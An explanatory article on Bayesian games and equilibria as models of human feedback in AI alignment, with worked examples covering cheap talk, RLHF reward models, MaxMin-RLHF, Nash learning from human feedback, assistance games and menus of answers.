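# Bayesian games and Bayesian Nash equilibrium when human preferences are uncertain in AI alignment

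## What is a Bayesian game, and how can human feedback be described as one?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model in which several parties, called players, make decisions that affect one another, and at least one player lacks some relevant fact, most often what another player wants. Players assign probabilities to whatever they do not know and choose what is best for them on average. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the model in three papers published in 1967 and 1968. According to Econlib, an online economics library, he started from John Nash's work of the early 1950s, in which players know each other's preferences, and asked what would change if they did not. Harsanyi shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten.

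AI alignment aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and the missing fact is usually a human preference. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. Those judgements are imperfect evidence of what people want, and someone who knows that her judgements will shape the finished system may choose them to influence it. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the process into an AI system, a source of feedback, and a proxy that stands in for the feedback during learning. They add that when people's values conflict, the main difficulty is that people may report their preferences strategically. A Bayesian game can model both the uncertainty about preferences and the strategic reporting.

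### Harsanyi's construction

Before Harsanyi, game theory dealt almost entirely with games of complete information, in which every player knows the rules, including everyone's payoffs (numbers that measure how much a player values each outcome). Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, attributed the lack of progress on other games to an infinite regress of expectations. For example, an annotator judges a model's outputs, a developer trains the model on those judgements, and neither knows what the other wants. The annotator's best move depends on what she expects the developer to want, what she thinks the developer expects her to want, what she thinks the developer thinks she expects, and so on. With n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, or 9 and 81 in a ten-player game.

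Harsanyi solved this problem by adding a chance mechanism, called Nature, to the game. Before anyone acts, Nature draws a type for each player, which contains all of that player's private information. Each player sees only her own type, but all the players know the probabilities of Nature's draw, which are called the prior. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about one move, Nature's draw, in a game whose rules everyone knows. Similarly, poker players know what cards are in the deck but can't see each other's hands.

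In his own example, two firms compete on price, and neither is sure of the other's costs. The game opens with four random draws. Two set the firms' costs and finances, and two set how much each firm knows about its rival. Each firm sees its own costs and information, and knows the joint probabilities of all four draws. The draws about information stop the regress because they make a firm's beliefs about its rival part of its type. Since everybody knows the odds of every combination of types, everybody can work out what each type believes about the others, to any depth. In the lecture slides *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) sums up a type as a player's "tastes and thoughts".

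The construction can represent a player's ignorance of what result a combination of actions will have, how much somebody values that result, or which actions somebody has available. Harsanyi reduced all three to ignorance about payoffs. For instance, an action that a player cannot take is equivalent to one with a payoff so bad that the player never takes it. This is convenient for describing feedback because the same formal object can represent both an annotator's tastes and her knowledge of whether an answer is true.

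The beliefs of each type of each player must be conditional probabilities derived from a single lottery, the common prior. Not every set of beliefs meets this condition. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by \`Bayesian' Players, Part III*, showed that when such a lottery exists, it is essentially unique. Whether real people's beliefs come from a common prior is open to doubt.

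Harsanyi also described the lottery as selecting the players themselves from populations of possible players, which is close to how a company recruits annotators from a pool whose make-up it roughly knows. Selten suggested to him that every type could instead be treated as a separate player, who chooses an action in case the lottery selects it. Three annotators with two possible types each then make a game of six players, three of whom end up taking part. Selten's version makes the definition of equilibrium easier to remember, since it requires all six players to do as well as they can.

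### Strategies and equilibria

In a Bayesian game with players 1 to n, each player i has a set of possible types Tᵢ and a set of actions Aᵢ. The prior p(t₁, …, tₙ) gives the probability of each combination of types. Player i's payoff is uᵢ(a, t) when the players' actions are a and their types are t. A strategy sᵢ is a rule that assigns an action sᵢ(tᵢ) to each of player i's possible types. It has to cover even the types that player i turns out not to have, because the other players don't know player i's type and can only respond to the whole rule.

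On learning her own type, a player updates the prior to a posterior over everyone else's types, which the symbol t₋ᵢ denotes:

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / p(tᵢ)

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies such that, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ,

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t),

where both sums run over all the possible types of the other players. In words, each type of each player does best in expectation, given the prior and the others' strategies. The name reflects the link with Nash's older concept, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery yields an equilibrium of the original game with incomplete information. One can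 also let each player choose her whole rule before learning her type and maximise her average payoff over all types. As long as every type has some positive probability, this leads to the same equilibria.

An equilibrium strategy may be a player's best choice only if the other players behave in a certain way and the prior is right. A dominant strategy doesn't depend on these conditions, because it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes, works through the standard example, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, a bid of 100 wins the painting for 80, and no other bid does better. If the highest rival bid is 120, she could win only by paying 120, a loss of 20, so she does best to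 bid 100 and lose. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can bid her true value without knowing anything about what the others want. If the winner had to pay her own bid, she would bid below 100, by an amount that depended on her beliefs about her rivals.

A scheme for training on human feedback is strategyproof if honest reporting is at least as good for each person as any other report, whatever the others report. It is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting is best for each person in expectation, given that the others are honest and the prior is right. The second condition is easier to meet, but honest reporting may no longer be best if the prior is wrong or others misreport.

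In many interactions players move in sequence, and a Bayesian Nash equilibrium can then depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose an annotator threatens to quit if the developer audits her labels, although quitting would leave her worse off than accepting the audit. If the developer believes the threat and never audits, neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone, so the outcome is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out by requiring players to act in their own interest at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach, and after an audit it would be in the annotator's interest to stay.

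Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), notes for an MIT course, gives the equilibrium conditions for a game in which a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Each type of sender sends only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver responds. The receiver responds to every possible message in the way that is best given its belief about the sender's type. That belief must follow from Bayes' rule after any message that some type sends. If no type sends a message, applying the rule would mean dividing by zero, so the receiver may hold any belief after it.

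### How training on feedback usually works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the predominant method for aligning language models, is defined without reference to players or types. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes its standard form. The developer first trains a language model further on a small collection of good example answers. People then look at a prompt with two of the model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer converts these comparisons into scores using the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each answer y has a hidden score r(y) and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores 1 point higher is preferred with probability 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher with probability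 88%. The developer trains a neural network, the reward model, to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The developer then freezes the reward model and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that it maximises the average score minus a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has drifted from that of the starting model. Without it, the language model would find answers that score well only because the reward model scores them incorrectly.

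A preference model is a learned function that returns the probability that one answer beats another, instead of a score for each. The Bradley-Terry formula also produces such probabilities, but only ones that can be computed from differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons show how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either is.

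In game-theoretic terms, the Bradley-Terry formula is an assumption about strategy, namely that people label according to their preferences, with mistakes that become rarer as they prefer one answer more strongly. It leaves out whether labelling differently would serve them better. Rawat objects that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that how a platform hires them also affects whose preferences it collects. On this view, the rules for collecting feedback deserve as much attention as the statistics that follow, and describing feedback as a game is a way to study those rules.

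### Turning feedback into a game

The modeller must first decide who the players are. In a conversation between one user and an assistant, the natural players are the user, who says something, and the AI, which chooses a reply. When a model is trained on many people's labels, the players are instead the annotators, who choose the labels, and the developer, who chooses the rule that turns those labels into a model. The learning algorithm only carries out the developer's rule.

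This affects the mathematics because it determines whether the receiver can commit to a rule in advance. Without commitment, the receiver does whatever is best for it once the message has arrived, and the sender anticipates this. Wolitzky points out that a receiver with commitment can achieve more outcomes, since it can promise responses that it would later prefer not to give. A developer who fixes the training procedure before the first label arrives can commit in this way, but an assistant that simply gives the answer it now thinks best cannot.

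Next comes the content of a type. Tastes are the obvious candidate: this user likes short answers, that one wants every caveat. But a label can also be wrong because the annotator was tired, and for questions of fact her opinion about the truth matters more than what she likes. What goes into the type changes what the receiver should conclude. Suppose that a user prefers short answers with probability 0.6 and long ones with probability 0.4, and that the user labels honestly but picks the wrong answer one time in five. A single label for the short answer raises the probability that the user likes short answers from 0.6 to

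(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86.

After a second independent label for the short answer, the probability that the user prefers short answers rises to 0.96. The user's type can also include the error rate. If half of all users never make mistakes and the other half choose the wrong label 40% of the time, the average error rate is still 20%, and the first label still raises the probability to 0.86. But two agreeing labels raise it only to 0.93, because they may come from a careless user who made the same mistake twice. Two labels that disagree give no information about which answer the user prefers, but they prove that the user is careless.

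The last choice is what payoff each player receives. In an assistance game, the human and the AI receive the same payoff, and only the human knows what it is. Annotators who train a model together may want different things from it, and then each has a reason to push the model toward what she wants. Cai and colleagues count two models of truthful reporting as games of this kind, a dynamic Bayesian game by Hao and Duan and the "RLHF Game" of Sun and colleagues. A paid annotator may care about her fee and her time, and not about how the model behaves.

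| Situation | Players | A type contains | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user instructs an assistant | User, AI | What the user wants | Shared |
| Several people's labels train one model | Annotators, with a developer who sets the rule | Each annotator's tastes, perhaps her error rate | In conflict, at least partly |
| Paid workers check answers for accuracy | Annotators, developer | What each annotator believes to be true, and how careful she is | Pay and effort for the annotators, accuracy for the developer |

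The facts alone don't determine any of these choices. The same click on a thumbs-up button can be modeled as a message in an assistance game, a vote in a contest or a piece of paid work, and the three games have different equilibria.

### A worked example

The simplest case has one user, one AI and a shared goal. The user wants a short answer with probability 0.6 and a long one with probability 0.4. The AI knows these odds but not which answer the user wants. The user sends one of two messages, "short" or "long", and the AI reads it and gives a short or a long answer. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the answer is the length the user wants and 0 if it is not. The message does not directly affect the payoffs, so game theorists call it cheap talk.

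In the honest equilibrium, the user names the length she wants and the AI complies. After the message "short", the AI assigns posterior probability 1 to the user wanting a short answer, so its best response is to give one. The same holds for "long". Neither type of user would change her message, since a false message would give her a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The answer always fits, so the expected payoff is 1.

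In another equilibrium, the user says "long" when she wants a short answer and "short" when she wants a long one, and the AI does the opposite of what it reads. The AI's posterior is again certain and its answer is always the right length, so this equilibrium is also worth 1. If the user switched to saying what she meant, she would get the wrong length.

In the third equilibrium the user says "short" whatever she wants and the AI ignores her. The message carries no information, so the posterior equals the prior, and the AI does best with a short answer, which fits with probability 0.6, where a long one would fit with probability 0.4. The user cannot improve on this because no message has any effect. The literature calls this a babbling equilibrium. It needs a word about the message "long", which nobody sends here. Bayes' rule leaves the AI free to believe what it likes on receiving it, and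 if it goes on believing 0.6, a short answer is still best and the equilibrium is perfect Bayesian too. (A user who tossed a coin to choose her message would produce the same result without any unsent message.)

Each player has four strategies that involve no randomising. The list shows every combination of these strategies, with the expected payoff that both players receive.

| User's strategy | AI does as told | AI does the opposite | AI always answers short | AI always answers long |
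|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always "short" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always "long" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Since the payoffs are shared, an equilibrium is an entry with nothing larger in its row or column. The two entries of 1 are equilibria, and so are the two entries of 0.6 at the bottom of the third column, which are the same babbling equilibrium with a different useless message. The other entries of 0.6 are not equilibria. For example, if the user is honest and the AI always answers short, the AI could get 1 by acting on the user's message instead.

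Payoffs in the babbling equilibrium are also uneven, which the average of 0.6 doesn't show. Users who want short answers always get 1, while users who want long ones always get 0, whatever they say.

A shared goal makes honest communication possible but does not guarantee it. The philosopher David Lewis studied a closely related game, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments. The sexton of a church hangs no lantern, one or two to tell Paul Revere whether the British troops are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. Any code that gives each case a different number of lanterns would work, as long as both men use the same code. Blume and colleagues report that the usual technical criteria for discarding implausible equilibria rule nothing out in such games, because every equilibrium outcome can also arise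 in an equilibrium where all the messages are used. On Lewis's account, people settle on one equilibrium through agreement, through precedent or because one solution is obvious.

A language model trained on human text starts out with the ordinary meaning of "short", so we should expect the honest equilibrium in this example. Less verbal feedback is easier to misunderstand. Three stars out of five can mean that an answer was fine or that it was disappointing, depending on the person. In the table, an honest user gets zero when the AI takes each message to mean its opposite, which is worse than when the AI ignores the messages.

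### Costless messages when interests differ

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the general theory of such messages when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things. The example of answer length extends to this case. Let t be the best length from the AI's point of view. It depends on the user's needs, only the user knows it, and it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The user always wants an answer longer than t by a fixed amount b, perhaps because she does not bear the cost of producing it. If the AI chooses length a, its payoff is −(t − a)² and hers is −(t + b − a)².

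Complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium. If the AI believed every report, a user with need t would report t + b to get the length she wanted, and the AI, expecting this, would stop believing the reports. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the user in effect reveals only which of several intervals t lies in. The AI responds with the length that is best on average for that interval, here its midpoint. A user on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints. Wolitzky uses this condition to derive a rule for the borders, under which each interval is 4b longer than the one before it.

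With b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, with the border at 0.3. A user below the border gets an answer of length 0.15, and a user above it gets one of length 0.65. A user exactly at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. A user at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to the shorter answer, so she has no reason to exaggerate. With more precise messages she would exaggerate slightly, but here the smallest possible exaggeration would lengthen the answer too much. The AI's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it received no message. With b = 0.02, five intervals are possible and the error falls to 0.0065.

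The babbling equilibrium, in which the AI ignores what the user says, exists at every value of b, including zero. Under some further assumptions, which this example satisfies, Crawford and Sobel showed that both sides prefer in advance the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in that equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are closer. As b grows, the preferences move apart and the border between the two intervals, at 0.5 − 2b, moves down. When b reaches 0.25, the lower interval has vanished and only the babbling equilibrium remains.

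## How does this differ from optimising a single fixed reward model?

In the example with two answer lengths, an AI that always gave the short answer earned 0.6, and an AI that acted on an honest message earned 1. A developer who trained a single reward model on labels from that population would get the first AI. Six labels in ten would favour the short answer, so the reward model would score it higher, and the language model would learn to give it to everyone.

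Standard training with a reward model assumes that one scoring function fits everybody. The function takes the prompt as an input, so a request to keep the answer short can change the scores, but two people who type the same words get the same scores however else they differ. Standard training also assumes that people would label in the same way regardless of how the developer meant to use the labels. Because the reward model is fixed before the language model starts learning from it, training doesn't reward the language model for finding out more about the person it is answering.

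### When a fixed reward loses nothing

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied an assistance game with two phases. In the learning phase, a human and a robot take turns acting, and the robot learns about the human's reward function from her actions. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and gets no further information about the reward. They proved that the robot's best policy in deployment is to maximise the average reward under its posterior. In that phase, a robot that is still unsure what the human wants can therefore replace its posterior with a single fixed reward function, the posterior average, and perform just as well.

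The proof is short. Let R(y; t) be the reward for answer y when the user's type is t, let p(t) be the posterior, and let π(y) be the probability that the AI gives answer y. Expected reward is a double sum, and the order of summation makes no difference:

Σₜ p(t) Σᵧ π(y) R(y; t) = Σᵧ π(y) R̄(y), where R̄(y) = Σₜ p(t) R(y; t).

The right-hand side contains only the average reward R̄, not the individual types, so it is largest when the AI always gives the answer with the highest average reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't depend on the type either, so the argument still holds if one is added.

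In the paper's example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, but only she knows θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1, and can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. The prior mean of θ is 1/2, so 50 of each is worth 50 on average and 90 of one item only 45. If the human first makes two items herself, and chooses two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, then after seeing two staples the robot's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6. The robot should then behave exactly as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average.

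The result depends on both conditions. If the AI will learn something before it acts, it can make a different choice for each thing it might learn, and its expected reward is then at least as high as from the best single choice. In the paperclip example, suppose the human also makes one of each item when θ is in the middle third and two paperclips when it is in the top third. The robot then earns 75, 50 or 75, each with probability 1/3, for an average of 66.7, compared with 50 without the demonstration. If people react to how the AI learns, the AI must also interpret the data differently. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the human sometimes does better by choosing her two items to teach the robot.

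Training a reward model keeps only the best-fitting set of scores, whereas a posterior average also includes others that fit almost as well. Suppose the labels leave an 80% chance that users find a certain joke mildly pleasant, worth 1, and a 20% chance that they find it deeply offensive, worth −10. The most probable reward function ranks the joke above a plain answer worth 0.5. But the joke's average reward is −1.2, so the plain answer is the better choice. The theorem therefore supports optimising a fixed reward when that reward is the posterior average, which the usual training procedure does not compute.

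### Three groups who disagree

Differences between people are easier to see with three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C. Suppose 40% of users rank them A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 30% rank them C, A, B. Everyone gets a utility of 1 from her favourite, 0.5 from her second choice and 0 from her last. The average utilities are then

- A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55
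- B: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.50
- C: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45

By the argument above, A is the AI's best choice if it must answer immediately and knows nothing about the user.

A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on this population also puts A on top, though it describes the population badly. If raters compare each pair equally often and label honestly, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C. These scores imply that 53% of raters prefer A to B, when 70% do. They also imply that 57% prefer A to C, when 60% prefer C to A. The majorities run in a circle, with A beating B by 70 to 30, B beating C by 70 to 30, and C beating A by 60 to 40. No set of scores can reproduce that, because a higher score for A than B and for B than C forces a higher score for A than C. A language model that maximises these scores always gives A. (A strong penalty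 for drift would preserve some variety. With λ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, the trained model would give A 75% of the time, B 20% and C 5%.)

The reward model agrees with average utility here partly by luck. Suppose the largest group hardly cares which answer it gets, and its utilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. C now has the highest average utility, 0.45, and A the lowest, 0.23. The rankings haven't changed, so honest raters would make the same choices and the reward model would still put A first. When raters choose without error, their comparisons show which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

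A reward model also gives some people a motive to misreport their preferences. The group that ranks A last gets 0 from a model that always gives A, but it could get its second choice by claiming to rank C first.

### An impossibility result for one reward

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to put a lower limit on how badly a single reward model can serve a group. They divided the population into groups, where group k makes up a share η(k) and has its own probabilities of preferring one answer to another. Training a single reward model on everyone's labels fits the weighted average of those probabilities. The labels don't record who gave them, so this averaging happens without anyone choosing it.

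They then measured how far a group u is from the others by Σₖ η(k) · TV(pᵤ, pₖ), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. According to their theorem, the model trained on the single reward falls short of a model made for group u by at least a constant times this sum. This minimum shortfall is larger for groups that differ more from the rest and for groups with a smaller share.

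The reasoning about averages is sound for two groups, but the stated bound is too strong for three or more. For example, with three equal groups and two answers, one group might be indifferent, another might prefer the first answer 80% of the time, and the third might prefer it 20% of the time. The average is 50%, so the shared reward model fits the indifferent group perfectly, even though that group differs from the other two and the formula assigns it a positive loss. A weaker claim still holds. If groups need different behaviour and one policy has to serve them all without knowing who is asking, at least one group gets less than a model of its own would give it. Replacing the single reward with several would not remove this limit, because it comes from using one policy for everyone.

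Chakraborty and colleagues use an algorithm that sorts annotators into clusters by their labels and fits a separate reward model to each cluster, which amounts to estimating a small set of types. The language model then learns to maximise the reward of whichever cluster is currently worst off. In tests on models including the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2, this raised win rates over ordinary RLHF by more than 16% on average, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without reducing performance for the majority.

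The majority lost nothing because the groups' preferences were compatible. In one experiment, on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and barely cared about length, while the minority wanted brevity and barely cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both. The three-answer example has no such compromise. The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives each answer a third of the time, and everybody gets 0.5. The largest group drops from 1 to 0.5, and the average falls from 0.55 to 0.50. One may still prefer that outcome as fairer, but the method doesn't make full use of the cluster labels, since the finished model doesn't use them to work out which kind of user it is talking to.

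### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) addresses cyclic majority preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which can represent these cycles because it doesn't have to reduce each answer to one number. Two policies then compete, and each one's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, which gives a policy that does well against every rival.

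In the three-answer example the equilibrium policy gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.4. Against this mix, a rival that always gives A wins half the time when it meets A, 70% of the time when it meets B and 40% of the time when it meets C:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5

The same sum also comes to 0.5 for a rival that always gives B or always gives C, so no policy can beat the lottery more than half the time. By contrast, a policy that always gives A loses 60 to 40 to one that always gives C. Voting theorists described such lotteries as early as 1965.

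This protection lowers average utility. The mix averages 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.50, less than the 0.55 from always giving A. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call Nash learning more pessimistic than reward-based training because it prepares for the worst opponent, and they doubt that this is always the right objective. An assistant usually has no opponent, since a user who receives A doesn't compare it with an answer that a rival system would have chosen to beat it. The guarantee makes more sense for a developer who worries that a majority of users would prefer a competitor's model, or who has only comparisons and can't tell how strongly people feel.

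How much the two methods differ also depends on how closely a reward model can fit the preferences. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the preferences exactly, the answer with the highest score beats every other by a majority, and both methods always give that answer when there is no penalty. Koriyama and Liang studied versions with a penalty and payoffs that may be a transformation of the preference probabilities. They showed that when those payoffs are close to a difference between two scores, the first step of a natural algorithm for Nash learning nearly reproduces the result of reward-based training, and the second step makes the main correction for circular preferences.

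Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked which properties of Nash learning depend on using the preference probabilities themselves as payoffs. They proved that if one answer beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), the method still picks it when the payoffs are distorted, as long as every majority remains a majority. A preference model can therefore misjudge the size of the majorities and still lead to the Condorcet winner. When there is no Condorcet winner, standard Nash learning mixes several answers in proportions that depend on the payoffs. In the example, the mix would be a third of each answer if only the direction of each majority counted, not its size. Shi and colleagues also proved that no smooth transformation of the preferences can guarantee that the mix matches a chosen target. In the example, B and C are each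 the favourite of 30% of users, but the equilibrium gives C twice as often as B.

This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, unlike the Bayesian ones in the previous section. The players are two policies, and their payoff matrix is the same whoever the user turns out to be. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which develops risk-sensitive versions of the contest, defines each entry of the matrix as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to the other, so the types are averaged out before the game begins. Neither policy has private information, so neither has anything to infer from the other's actions. The game is Bayesian only in the trivial sense that every game is, with one possible type per player. Cai and colleagues likewise separate these two-policy contests, in their survey, from games between people who may report their preferences strategically.

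Circular preferences are a different problem from not knowing the user's type. The example with two lengths has only the second problem, because preferences between two answers cannot be circular. The short answer is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning gives it to everyone, just as reward-based training does. To do better, the AI has to find out what each user wants.

### Asking the user

If the AI asks which group the user belongs to and then gives her favourite, its payoff is 1 − c, where c is the time and annoyance the question causes. Asking is better than always giving A when 1 − c > 0.55, or c < 0.45. A user has no reason to lie, since her reply affects only the answer she gets.

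The AI only needs to narrow down which group the user belongs to. It could show her brief descriptions of A and B and ask which she prefers. The groups that rank A above B make up 70% of users, and A is the best guess for them. Anyone who picks B must belong to the group that likes B best. Asking this question raises the expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.85, before any penalty for asking. Raters make the same comparison during training, but their choices are averaged over everybody, whereas the user's choice changes the answer she receives.

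| Policy | Ranks A, B, C (40%) | Ranks B, C, A (30%) | Ranks C, A, B (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Nash learning (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Best for the worst-off group (a third each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ask "A or B?", then answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 − cost |
| Ask which group, then answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − cost |

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, makes the case for building AI systems around this possibility. Shah explained it on the podcast TalkRL by comparing two designs. In reward learning, one module works out what people want and another then acts to bring it about. In assistance, a single module does both. It treats the reward function as an unknown fact about the human and learns about it when doing so will help it act better later.

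In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her. All three pies need the same crust, so an assistive robot makes the crust, asks Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finishes the pie. To plan this, the robot has to know when it makes the crust that it will learn more before it needs a filling. According to Shah, the reward-learning design can't express this plan because its acting module can't choose to ask Alice a question.

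His paper also shows that assistance is equivalent to reward learning when all communication happens before any action. This fits with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem that the robot can work from a fixed average reward once there is nothing left to observe. Assistance therefore has an advantage only in tasks where learning and acting overlap, such as writing software with a person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) criticises autocomplete tools such as Copilot for predicting or replacing what the user would do instead of complementing it. Assistance has much less to offer on a factual question with one correct answer, since there may be no hidden preference worth asking about.

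The figure of 0.45 depends on the prior, and an assistant that knows more should ask less. If earlier messages have raised the probability that the user ranks A first to 90%, with 5% for each of the other groups, giving A is already worth 0.925. Asking is then worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.075. If it lowers the payoff by more, a fixed rule such as "always ask" would serve this user badly, just as "always give A" would serve a user who ranks A last badly.

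### Letting users choose from a menu

The AI can produce several answers and let the user choose one, instead of asking her what she wants. She doesn't have to describe her type, because her choice reveals the relevant part of it. In the three-answer example, a menu of all three answers is worth 1 minus the effort of reading them. A menu of A and B is worth 0.85, the same as the question "A or B?", because it is the same question with the answers already written out. Choosing honestly is also a dominant strategy here, as long as nobody uses her choice to train a later model.

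In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) worked out how well menus can do when there are many possible answers. A model offers k answers and a rival offers one, and the model succeeds if the user likes something on the menu at least as much as the rival's answer. A suitable policy succeeds with probability at least k/(k + 1) against every rival, whatever the mix of preferences. That is 1/2 for one answer, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for nine. They also proved that no method can guarantee more in general.

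Their argument uses a game among k + 1 policies, each of which produces one answer and wins if the user strictly prefers that answer to all the others. If the policies are identical, each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1) by symmetry, because at most one answer can be the strict favourite. If the shared policy is an equilibrium, a rival that replaces one copy cannot win more often than that. The remaining k answers therefore satisfy the user at least k/(k + 1) of the time. As in Nash learning, the players are policies without private information, and the types enter only when a real user picks from the menu.

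However, asking an ordinary model for several answers may achieve nothing. Where a Condorcet winner exists, Nash learning always gives it, so k samples are k copies of the same answer. Cai and Zheng proved that for some populations, a menu sampled from the Nash policy succeeds barely more than half the time, however long the menu is. For example, in the case with two lengths, a model trained to give the short answer offers only short answers, and 40% of users still don't get what they want.

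In the equilibrium of Cai and Zheng's game, the model varies its answers more. With a menu of two in the same example, each answer is short with probability 0.55 and long with probability 0.45. The user then finds the length she wants on the menu about 76% of the time, up from 60%, but a model that wrote one short and one long answer would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng chose independent samples because developers already train models to give one answer at a time, a system can generate the samples in parallel, and the number of possible menus grows exponentially with k. In the worst case, the guarantee of k/(k + 1) for independent samples is as good as that of any coordinated menu, but coordination does better in an easy case like this one.

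Menus therefore let types sort themselves if the answers differ in ways that matter to users and users can tell which answer suits them. Users can judge length or tone, but someone who asks a medical question because she doesn't know the answer can't judge which of three diagnoses is right, and her choice mostly reveals which one she finds plausible or reassuring. Reading the options also takes effort, and a user who has to read nine essays to find the right one might have preferred to answer a clarifying question. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could instead train a small auxiliary model to choose for the user based on her characteristics and past behaviour. This saves her the reading but requires the system to guess her type again.

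### Can a reward model reward asking?

Raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback don't have to judge single answers. They could judge whole conversations, and a useful question would then earn credit for the better answer that follows it. Shah himself made this point on TalkRL, where he distinguished how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and said that learning from human feedback can produce a system that behaves like an assistant in his sense.

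The three-answer example supports his claim. Suppose raters from the three groups act as the user, and asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.1. Everyone then gets 0.9 from a conversation in which the AI asks and then gives the right answer. The 40% who rank A first prefer getting A immediately, which gives them a payoff of 1. The other 60% prefer the conversation with the question, so it beats an immediate A by 60 to 40. It also beats an immediate B or C by 70 to 30. Asking is now a Condorcet winner, so Nash learning selects it, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison also gives it the highest score. The preference cycle among A, B and C remains, but it no longer affects the outcome.

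If raters see only the AI's first turn, the result is reversed. A question alone gives the user nothing yet, while giving A immediately pleases 70% of raters at least somewhat, so a language model trained on those labels would learn to guess. The objection to fixed reward models is therefore strongest against models that score each reply by itself. A single function that scores whole conversations can give a high score whenever the user ends up with what she said she wanted. It then treats different types differently without containing a separate reward for each.

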